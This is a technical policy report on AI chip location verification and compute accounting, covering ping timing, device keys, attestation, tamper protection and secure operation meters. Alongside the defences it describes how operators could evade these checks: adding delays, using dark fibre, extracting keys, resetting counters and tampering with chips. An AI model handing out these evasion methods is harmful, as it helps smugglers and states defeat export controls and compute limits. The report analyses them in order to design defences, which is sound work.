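# Hardware provisions for extending AI chip location checks to compute accounting

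## What a location check does and what counting compute requires

AI chips are processors for the large matrix calculations of machine learning, and most of the advanced ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Policy researchers have proposed two kinds of evidence that these chips could supply. In a location check, a chip signs a reply to a server's message, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Compute accounting produces a trustworthy total of the computation done by a chip, a cluster of chips or a training run. The verifier, who checks this evidence, might be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state. The operator owns or runs the chip and may have reason to misreport its use. A provision is a hardware feature that is present when the chip leaves the factory, whether or not any rule yet uses it. Location checks and compute accounting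 share only some of their circuitry, so a government that orders location checks has to decide whether to ask for the extra compute accounting hardware at the same time.

Since 2022, US rules have limited the sale of high-end AI chips to China and several other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so officials need evidence from the chip itself to know where it ended up.

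### The ping protocol

Satellite positioning would seem the obvious method, but GPS signals reach data centres poorly and forging them is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a working attack that cost its inventors about $200. The study settled on timing instead. It relies on landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known addresses that the verifier trusts, and a check runs as follows:

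1. The landmark server opens an encrypted connection to the chip, generates a fresh random message, sends it and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the message with its device key, a secret cryptographic key unique to that chip, and returns the signature.
3. The server notes the time of arrival and tests the signature against the public half of the key, which the verifier keeps in a registry.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

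The message must be fresh and random, because otherwise the operator could collect signatures in advance and replay them from a computer near the landmark.

The conversion rests on the speed of light in glass. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km in a millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

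D = 200 × T

The server measures the round-trip time, R, and halves it, so D = 100 × R. Any time the chip spends on the signature increases both R and D, so this error never makes a distant chip appear closer than it is.

IAPS used real network timings to work through a case in which a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. A circle of that radius does not reach China. It does reach part of North Korea, but IAPS thought a chip with a one-way time under five milliseconds was unlikely to be there. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the radius to 4,848 km. That circle covers much of China, along with many other places. The verifier can no longer rule out that the chip is in China, which gives an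 investigator a reason to look but doesn't prove the chip is there.

With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's location to the region where the circles overlap. For export enforcement, one landmark is enough to clear a chip if the nearest restricted territory is farther than D from that landmark. IAPS estimated that this purpose would require at most several dozen landmarks worldwide, with the densest coverage in East Asia and eastern Europe, where permitted and restricted countries are close together.

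The landmark server can do all the timing. IAPS listed precise timekeeping among the things a chip might need, but noted that the landmark's clock could be enough. A chip that locks itself when a check is overdue would still need to measure how much time had passed.

The chip also doesn't need to store anything between checks except its key. It keeps no record of the last message or of how many checks it has passed. If an operator cuts the power for a month, the next reply will be as good as any earlier one, and if congestion spoils a measurement, the server tries again a minute later. However, each check covers only its own moment, so good replies on Monday and Friday do not establish where the chip was on Wednesday.

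Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the location check does not reveal an exact address or the data on the chip. Disclosing so little makes the check easier for operators to accept, but it also makes the check of little direct use for counting compute.

### Accuracy, attacks and cost

Osaka is about 400 km from Tokyo, so the 933 km limit in the example is more than double the true distance. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart, and found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, roughly nine times as far away. Researchers can correct for some of this by calibrating each landmark against the others. The best algorithms that IAPS surveyed had a median error under 10 km where landmarks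 were plentiful, though the study gave a range of 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods in general. A later estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays the number from another outlet. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other.

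Operators can easily slow a chip's replies, which widens the region where the chip might be. IAPS cites a 2010 demonstration in which added delays moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected. Adding delay gains the operator little if the check only tests whether a chip is outside a restricted country, because the verifier can refuse to clear any chip whose replies exceed a fixed time limit.

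Speeding up the replies is the more serious threat. An operator can rent dark fibre, which is unused private cable, to avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can defeat calibrated estimates, which assume ordinary congestion, but it can't beat the hard limit of 200 km per millisecond, because light moves no faster in a rented fibre than in a public one. To beat that limit, an operator would need something faster than ordinary fibre, such as a radio or laser link. The verifier could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. But the honest chip in Tokyo would then have a radius of about 1,400 km, large enough to include parts of north-eastern China. IAPS's trials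 with real timings suggested that this stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

Two other attacks don't interfere with the network. An intruder who gains control of a third of the landmarks can shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 km, according to work that IAPS reviews. An operator who extracts the device key can load it into another machine in a permitted country and have that machine answer the location check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) responds to this second weakness by proposing to identify chips by physical quirks of the hardware.

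The security modules already on Nvidia and AMD chips could probably run the protocol after a firmware update, with no new silicon. The IAPS study estimated that the system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Its tentative figures were $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At the middle of those ranges, fifty servers would cost about $750,000 over three years, excluding the programmers who would write the firmware and the investigators who would follow up failed checks.

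CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is less optimistic. CSET judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections passed. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS all fell short on security, and some also failed other criteria. CSET then compared pings and physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and Tavenner reports that inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET therefore recommended pings, with inspectors to follow up on leads, at what it called a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warned that the shortcomings of location checks limit their net value and have had too little attention. The two studies agree on the method, but CSET's lower expectations of it deserve more weight because CSET modelled detections as well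 as servers.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the tool combines server telemetry with communication delays. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date or list of chip models. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory for advanced chips.

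### Why regulators count training compute

A chip can be where its export licence requires and still be used for work that the licensing government would object to. A company in a restricted country may rent it over the internet, or its owner may use it to train a model large enough to fall under a safety rule. Neither use affects the round-trip time measured in a location check. To learn anything about the training, a verifier needs to count the computation the chip performs.

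O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe compute accounting as signed measurements of the computational activity in a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

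Regulators are interested in training compute because it loosely tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's performance improves as a power law in its compute, data and parameters, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. Compute is also easier to police than data and algorithms, which can be copied at no cost and carried anywhere, because chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. It is a crude measure of danger, since better algorithms get more out of each operation and make a fixed threshold outdated. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

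The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the systemic-risk class, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers to calculate their own compute. That may be enough for a company overseen by a domestic regulator, but two rival states that had agreed to cap training compute would want stronger evidence.

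### An example chip and cluster

Some round numbers give a sense of what such a count involves. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 on 16-bit arithmetic. Chips rarely reach their peak in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation this one performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

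10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

One chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 such chips would need 58 days, with each chip performing 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The same cluster would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little under six days.

Suppose a verifier has only location checks, which show that 50,000 chips exist and are in a permitted country. From the chips' peak speed, it can calculate that they could perform at most 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, sixteen times the amount in the old American rule. But it can't tell whether they completed six large training runs at 40% utilisation or none at all because they spent the year answering customers' questions with finished models. IAPS suggested that detecting a large cluster would allow a ballpark estimate of the model in training. That is reasonable as a first filter, but the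 estimate is too rough to test compliance with a numerical limit.

A rule based on cluster size can also miss large runs. The revoked order also required reports on clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. The example cluster has a peak of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half that threshold, and still completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

### What each task needs from the chip

The provisions needed for accounting follow from the ways an operator could cheat. Suppose the operator of the example cluster carries out a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 days, and then tries to report less than 10^26. It would have to keep slightly more than a sixth of the FLOP out of the count.

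The simplest way to hide computation is to reset the count. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find bugs and slow code, but the user can reset them. Accounting needs a secure meter, a count that the operator can neither change nor reset. The running total must also survive a shutdown, so it has to be stored in a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up and that persists without power. A location check needs neither feature because the server can repeat a failed ping, whereas past computation can't be repeated in order to count it.

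An operator who cannot lower the total number of operations can still dispute what they were for or when they happened. It might claim that a fifth of them took place before a treaty came into force, or that they belonged to a different model. A usage log shows how the total built up, and links its records so that the verifier can detect changes and deletions. A secure clock, which the operator cannot set, stop or slow unnoticed, dates those records. To establish which operations were part of a given training run, the verifier needs workload attestation, a signed statement about what the chip computed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, could support such statements. They add that secure meters and a small cryptographic module might be enough for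 counting alone.

Finally, the operator might leave about 8,400 of its 50,000 chips out of the report. No meter can prevent this, because the chips that do report may all report accurately. The verifier needs a list of the chips that exist and a way to notice which ones aren't reporting. A location scheme helps because it already depends on a registry of chips and regular contact with them. Contact for accounting can be much slower, since a signed total is just as useful if it arrives a week late, whereas a location check needs a prompt reply over a fast connection.

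The table compares what the two tasks require. The location entries assume that the landmark server does the timing and that the chip does not lock itself.

| Hardware feature | Location check | Compute accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Device key and signing circuit | Needed | Needed |
| Root of trust (the part that holds the key and checks firmware before it runs) | Needed to protect the key | Needed to protect the key and the count |
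| Protection against physical tampering | Needed around the key | Needed around the key, the meter and the stored total |
| Secure meter | Not needed | Needed |
| Monotonic counter | Not needed, as each random message is new | Needed |
| Tamper-evident usage log | Not needed | Needed to show how a total built up |
| Secure clock | Not needed | Needed to assign use to dates, but not for a lifetime total |
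| Trusted execution environment | Optional | Optional for a chip's total, useful for workload attestation |
| Workload attestation | Not needed | Needed for the total of a training run, but not of a chip |

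## Device keys, signed reports and protection against tampering

Nvidia's current data-centre chips already have the signing circuitry that location checks and compute accounting both need. Accounting demands more of this circuitry because the owner may have the most reason to break into the chip.

### How a chip gets its device key

A device key has two halves. The secret half stays in the chip and produces signatures. Anyone who has the public half can check a signature but can't make one.

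A manufacturer can create the secret in factory equipment and write it into the chip, or design the chip to generate it internally. The first method is simpler, but the verifier must then trust the factory not to keep a copy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs, reports that they store the secret in fuses, tiny links that the factory alters permanently. Nvidia also issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

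Nvidia uses a chain of keys to certify the security module in its network switches. A root key certifies an intermediate key at headquarters, which certifies keys for the individual manufacturing facilities, and those certify the devices. If one facility loses control of its key, Nvidia can revoke that key and leave the others in use.

### How the root of trust checks firmware

When the chip powers on, the root of trust runs first. Its initial code is in read-only memory, so nobody can change it after manufacture. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. This procedure, called secure boot, stops operators from installing their own firmware. It gives less protection against old Nvidia firmware with a known flaw, because that firmware still has a valid signature.

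The chip therefore also records which firmware it is running. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and mixes the hash with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key:

attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware hash)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can recover the secret from its output. Altered firmware produces a different hash and a different attestation key, so it can't sign as the approved version. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties the firmware to one physical chip.

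Nvidia's network cards use a similar scheme. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes two fingerprints in the certificates that the ConnectX-9 card creates at start-up. One covers the hardware configuration and the first changeable code, and the other covers the firmware that runs afterwards. A verifier can use the two fingerprints to tell at which stage a change occurred.

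### How a verifier tests a signed report

*EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI on protected processors, sets out the exchange for Nvidia's Hopper chips. With the addition of a register of licensed chips, a check would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number.
2. The GPU puts the number and its firmware measurements into a report and signs the report with its attestation key.
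3. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key through the device key to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks whether the issuer has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier tests the signature on the report and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.
6. The verifier looks up the device key in its register.

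An Nvidia GPU supplies two of the five certificates in its chain, and the driver on the host computer supplies the other three. The operator controls that computer, but this doesn't weaken the chain, because the certificates are public and the operator can't forge their signatures.

A certificate chain shows that a chip is genuine. The register adds who bought it and where the licence allows it to be. The register also helps expose stolen keys, because a key used in two distant places at once must have been copied.

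Nvidia both makes the chip and supplies the reference values for this check. Intel runs an independent verification service, but it checks only the evidence from Intel's own processors and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. A US regulator can probably accept that arrangement, but a Chinese inspector confirming American compliance with a treaty probably could not, because an American company would be vouching for American chips.

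The Open Compute Project, an industry body that writes shared data-centre standards, allows a device to have several certificate owners at once, each with its own root key. One chip could then sign reports for a national regulator under one root and for a treaty body under another. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor accepts customers' certificate chains alongside the factory one, as the company's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. But Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates for the external root-of-trust chips in some of its equipment. Even with separate root keys, both verifiers would still depend on the same firmware, and each would want its own engineers to examine it.

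### What current chips and open designs contain

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was the first GPU family with a trusted execution environment, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Nvidia calls the feature confidential computing. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists secure boot and hardware attestation among its foundations, and notes that it works only alongside an AMD or Intel protected environment on the server's main processor.

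The Blackwell generation has the same base. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the link between processor and GPU and on the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for these connections only after the attestation chain passes. In Vera Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia also provides attestation in the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network card. This matters for accounting because a training run uses many connected chips.

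All of these roots of trust are Nvidia's own designs. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open alternatives. OpenTitan, which Google and the engineering company lowRISC launched in 2019, is a complete design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a smaller block that a chip designer builds into a larger processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that one proposal for compute metering recommends such an open design for the monitoring processor.

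If the design is open, engineers from a rival state can search it for flaws and back doors. They would still have to confirm that the factory followed it, for example by taking apart randomly chosen finished chips and comparing their circuits with the design.

### How Fleet Intelligence uses the device key

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves to find hot spots, failing parts and idle machines. Nvidia said at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. It now also describes the software as a tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

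A small program on each server, called the agent, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, including utilisation, power, temperature, memory bandwidth and errors. The agent also requests signed firmware measurements from the GPU and forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values from Nvidia's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says this check runs daily or on demand. The company publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what the agent collects.

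Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* adds that the servers must not be running in confidential-computing mode. Hopper chips, including the H100, can join the service without attestation. The H100 has a device key, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use it, so the chip's entry on the dashboard depends entirely on software that the operator controls.

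Nvidia describes a signature on the firmware evidence but does not describe one on the utilisation readings. The agent sends the readings from a computer on which the operator has full administrative rights, so a dishonest operator could change them before they leave it. Operators had no motive to alter the readings while the tool was only for maintenance, but a compliance rule could give them one.

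Location has a similar weakness. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers assign their machines to "compute zones", which may stand for data centres, states or countries. A new machine is unassigned until the customer places it in a zone. The label therefore depends on what the customer reports, although EconoTimes reports that the tool also uses communication delays. The service keeps its data for 365 days by default, so an honest operator could use those records to estimate a year's computation, but a verifier would have no cryptographic evidence for the estimate.

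### Location rules that leave the device key unused

Some location rules would not require a signature from the chip. The draft Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. A company attestation here is a firm's own declaration, not a signed report from a chip.

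If the owner of 50,000 chips complies through annual audits, an auditor walks through the data centre, reads serial numbers and signs a form. Nobody collects public keys, tests whether the chips answer correctly or sets up a way to revoke a stolen key. The same is true if host software reports an address or a network delay and no chip signs the answer. The chips still have the signing circuitry, but a later accounting rule would require building the key register, the verification service and the firmware that connects them from scratch.

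So the claim that location checks prepare for compute accounting holds only for checks that use signed replies. Audits help accounting in a different way, by establishing that an outsider may enter the building and examine the hardware.

### When the owner is the adversary

Export enforcement mainly targets smugglers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggler has to hide a chip's location from its seller and the authorities. A legitimate owner usually has reason to cooperate with the verifier, since a good reply shows that its chips are where they should be.

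Under compute accounting, a chip's legitimate owner may want the report to be false. The owner has the chip for years, controls the electricity and cooling, can practise on spare chips and can tamper when no inspector is near. A state owner may also have laboratories that can cut a chip open and examine individual circuits. O'Gara and colleagues therefore ask for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states.

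Compute accounting also has more points of attack than a location check. A thief defeats a location check by extracting the device key and using it elsewhere. An operator who wants to hide computation can make the chip sign a false number with a genuine key by tampering with the counting circuit, or with the wires between that circuit and the stored total. Protection for accounting therefore has to cover everything from where the count begins to where the report is signed.

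Each chip has its own key, so an owner who breaks one chip still has to break the others separately. The operator in the earlier example had to keep the output of about 8,400 chips out of the count. If tampering cost $10,000 a chip, the operator would spend $84 million. That would not deter a state that had paid $1.5 billion for the cluster, at $30,000 a chip, but a protection that raised the cost of tampering to $100,000 a chip might. A protection can therefore be useful even if a skilled laboratory can defeat it, as long as defeating it on all 8,400 chips is too expensive.

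A flaw in the firmware removes this advantage, because the operator can exploit it on every chip without opening any. Nvidia can usually fix firmware with an update, and attestation shows which chips have the fix, but Nvidia can't update read-only boot code. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console, and no update could repair the consoles already sold. A similar flaw in an AI chip would undermine its reports for as long as the chip remained in use.

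### Seals, meshes and enclosures

Engineers distinguish protections by what happens during a break-in.

| Protection | Effect of a break-in | How the verifier finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | It leaves damage that the intruder can't easily repair or copy | An inspector examines the device |
| Tamper-resistant | Hard materials or buried circuits make it slow, expensive or likely to destroy the chip | Possibly never, if the intruder succeeds |
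| Tamper-responding | Sensors detect it and the device erases its keys | The device stops producing valid reports |

A product can combine different protections against tampering. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, has four levels. The second requires that tampering leave evidence, and the fourth requires a complete envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases secrets in response.

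IBM has sold cryptographic cards of this highest kind since the 1990s. A mesh, which is a flexible sheet carrying fine conductive tracks, surrounds the circuit board. A monitoring circuit with its own battery constantly measures the tracks. If a drill or blade cuts a track or connects two of them, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the keys. The battery keeps the monitor running if an intruder cuts the card's power.

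Another approach needs no battery because it derives a key from the enclosure itself. Vincent Immler, a co-author of the study by O'Gara and colleagues, published such a design, *B-TREPID*, with other researchers in 2018. The cover contains a grid of electrodes, and small manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of electrical capacitance. The device measures this pattern at start-up and turns it into a key that unlocks its other secrets. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the pattern changes, so the device derives the wrong key at the next start and the secrets remain locked.

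Heat is the first obstacle to putting an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A cryptographic card gives off tens of watts, while an H100 gives off up to 700 and needs a metal plate pressed against the chip to carry the heat away. Power cables and fast data links also have to pass through the enclosure, and every opening is a possible way in. Designers could instead enclose only a small security processor, which is easy to cool, but the wires between it and the AI chip would then run outside the enclosure, where the operator could interfere with them.

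Ansari compares two metering designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks over the AI chip, with no single boundary around them. The other puts one monitoring processor in an enclosure and routes the AI chip's data through it. Ansari judges the second design easier to harden, but notes that it creates a single point of failure and that its effect on performance is unknown.

Repairs also complicate tamper protection, because every legitimate opening destroys a seal or triggers a tamper response. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory 72. At the same rate, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about 4,500 such faults a year. A restart would clear many of them, but technicians would have to open or replace a good number of units. The verifier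 therefore needs either an approved repair service or a rule that the operator swaps whole sealed units and keeps the broken ones for inspection.

False alarms add to the work because a chip whose keys are wrongly erased can no longer prove its identity, even if it is physically sound. If each enclosure wrongly erased its keys once in 100 years on average, 50,000 enclosures would do so 500 times a year. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive or, if the key is derived from the enclosure, by programming the device to tolerate small changes in the pattern. The device needs some tolerance anyway because temperature and age alter the cover. But the more change it tolerates, the larger the hole an intruder can make without destroying the key.

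### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

In 2025, academic teams published several physical attacks on server processors, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to break the guarantee that the machine's owner can't read or alter protected data.

TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, also broke remote attestation. The team recovered attestation keys from Intel processors and could forge reports that passed verification. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the main processor to attest the software that controls the GPU, so the team could also make an unprotected AI workload appear protected.

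Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind. This is reasonable in the market they serve. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other customers and remote intruders, and relies on the cloud company for physical security. In compute accounting, the company responsible for physical security may itself be falsifying the report.

The attacks are weaker evidence that the GPU itself is vulnerable. They exploited memory modules that plug into the server's main board, whereas an AI GPU has its main memory in the same package as the processor, where it is harder to reach. The researchers did not extract a device key from an Nvidia GPU. A count that stays inside the GPU package would avoid the weakness they found, but a scheme that needs the server's main processor to describe the workload would still have it.

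### Whether tamper evidence is enough

Ansari argues that hardware for compute governance should aim for tamper-evident assurance, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rather than absolute tamper-proofing. IAEA inspectors attach seals to stores of nuclear material, install cameras and return to check them. The seals can be broken, but the system works by making it likely that inspectors will notice in time.

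Sampling strongly favours this argument. Suppose the operator has altered 8,400 of its 50,000 chips, or 16.8%, and an inspector picks n chips at random. If every altered chip shows the damage, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.168)^n

With 25 chips, P is about 99%. If the operator repairs seals so well that the inspector recognises only one altered chip in ten, it takes about 270 chips to reach the same 99%. An operator who hid part of the work on every chip would have to alter more chips and would be easier to catch. The verifier can therefore tolerate rather poor seals, provided that the operator can't forge them perfectly.

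Seals may not meet even this condition. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested well over a hundred kinds of commercial seal and defeated them quickly with simple tools. Inspectors would need seals that are hard to copy, and a way to tie each seal to its chip so that the operator can't swap in intact chips for the visit. An enclosure-derived key meets both needs, because the chip can't sign the inspector's message unless its original cover is intact.

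Timing is a more serious weakness in the analogy. The IAEA schedules inspections by how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon, and aims to detect diversion of the most sensitive material within a month. The example cluster completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, and one four times as large needs about two weeks. A quarterly inspection would discover the tampering after training had finished, when the developer could already have copied the model to many places. A treaty partner could still respond, and the prospect of discovery may deter tampering, but the inspection wouldn't prevent the run.

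Tamper evidence also requires someone to inspect the chip, and a government that admits inspectors to its nuclear plants may not admit them to data centres that handle military or commercial secrets. Tamper response can be detected remotely, because a chip that erases its key can no longer sign reports, and the verifier can notice their absence within days. A chip that has failed also stops reporting, so missing reports alone do not prove tampering. But if 8,400 chips stopped reporting in the same month, the verifier would have good reason to demand a visit.

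Ansari's standard is therefore sound for a treaty with frequent inspections and seals that are hard to copy. Where inspectors come rarely or not at all, the chip needs a tamper response that protects the device key and the count, in addition to tamper evidence. A manufacturer can add an outer seal to a finished server, but the sensors and key storage inside a chip package have to be part of the design before the chip is made.

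## Meters that count a chip's operations

A valid signature shows which chip sent an operation count, but the count may still be wrong. A verifier can trust the count only if it comes from a circuit that the operator can't influence. The performance counters already on AI chips don't meet this requirement, because the operator controls them.

### What performance counters record

A performance counter is a small register that counts how often a particular event occurs in the chip. Ansari cites a study from the research organisation RAND which found that the H100 tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic on its links to other GPUs and the host computer.

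Most operators see these counters through monitoring software, which turns them into rates. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring tool, DCGM, takes one sample a second by default and ten at most. One of the main readings, engine activity, is the fraction of an interval during which any part of the compute engine was busy. A busy chip can run at many different speeds, so a reading of 90% does not show how many operations it performed. To get a total for the 58-day run in the earlier example, a verifier would have to convert and add up about five million readings per chip, and the total would leave out any period with missing samples.

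The readings also lack distinctions that accounting would need. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the readings Nvidia has offered through one monitoring interface since the Hopper generation. Most of the arithmetic in training takes place in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. The interface reports their integer, 64-bit and 16-bit activity separately, along with one figure for all formats combined, but it has no separate figure for the 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that developers now use in training. Nvidia warns that on the Ampere generation and older chips, some readings depend on the same hardware, so software can't collect them at the same time.

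### Who can read and reset the counters

In 2018, researchers showed that one program could spy on another through a GPU's performance counters. Nvidia responded by letting administrators restrict access. Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page for developers, explains that administrators can always read the counters and can choose whether other users may. This restriction protects users from one another, but under compute accounting the administrator works for the operator, which is the party being checked.

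The operator can also reset the counters, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. To report the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as less than 10^26, it could reset every counter after twelve days of training. The counts from the remaining 57 days would add up to just under the limit, and each chip would sign the number its counters actually showed.

Resets and interruptions also have innocent causes. A user on Nvidia's developer forum found that a profiling tool would not run while DCGM was using the same counters, and was advised to turn DCGM off temporarily. A verifier therefore couldn't treat a gap in the record as evidence of cheating.

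### The conflict with confidential computing

Confidential computing isolates work on the GPU from the owner of the machine, which could help make counts trustworthy. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables the performance counters in the full version of this mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Nvidia also limits the server's remote-management processor to general information about the health of the card. Developers who need to tune their code can use a separate mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but unblocks the counters.

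So on current chips, the verifier gets strong evidence about the firmware in full confidential mode, but no count of operations. Getting a count requires the development mode, which removes a protection that confidential computing is supposed to give the customer. A cloud company whose customers pay for confidentiality could hardly run its whole cluster in that mode to satisfy a regulator.

The conflict comes from detailed readings, which accounting doesn't need. Reading a counter ten times a second produces 864,000 readings a day, which may show the timing of a model's layers, while one total a day shows roughly how hard the chip worked. A designer could keep a meter running inside the protected area and release only a signed total at long intervals. Nvidia would have to add this function, and its description leaves open whether the existing circuits keep counting in full confidential mode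 or stop.

### What a secure meter adds

A secure meter has to prevent resets. O'Gara and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a reset when an authority renews a chip's licence. Having no reset at all is safer, because a flaw in the firmware that controls it would let the operator reset the meter on every chip. The verifier doesn't need a reset, because it can read the meter at the start and end of a period and subtract, as an electricity company does. The total also has to survive a loss of power, which a monotonic counter ensures.

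The totals then need a protected path to the root of trust, the component that signs them. It will sign whatever reaches it, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a correct signature on corrupted input is worthless. If the totals passed through the host computer first, the operator could change them, as with Fleet Intelligence's readings. The meter should therefore be wired directly to the root of trust, out of reach of ordinary software. This is harder in chips made from several pieces of silicon, because the wires must cross the base layer that joins the pieces. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the pieces, so that each checks the identity of the others and will not operate with a replacement.

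The meter must also cover every circuit that can do useful arithmetic. On an H100, the ordinary cores reach about a seventh of the tensor cores' speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If the meter covered only tensor cores, an operator could hide some of the training by running it on the ordinary cores, though it would take longer.

Counting the arithmetic itself is fairly easy, because a tensor core works through instructions of known size. To multiply a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns, it performs

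operations = 2 × m × n × k

since each of the m × n results needs k multiplications and about as many additions. The largest 16-bit instruction on Hopper has m = 64, n = 256 and k = 16, which makes 524,288 operations. The meter can add that number whenever the instruction completes. At peak speed the example chip would complete about 1.9 billion such instructions a second, spread over hundreds of tensor cores.

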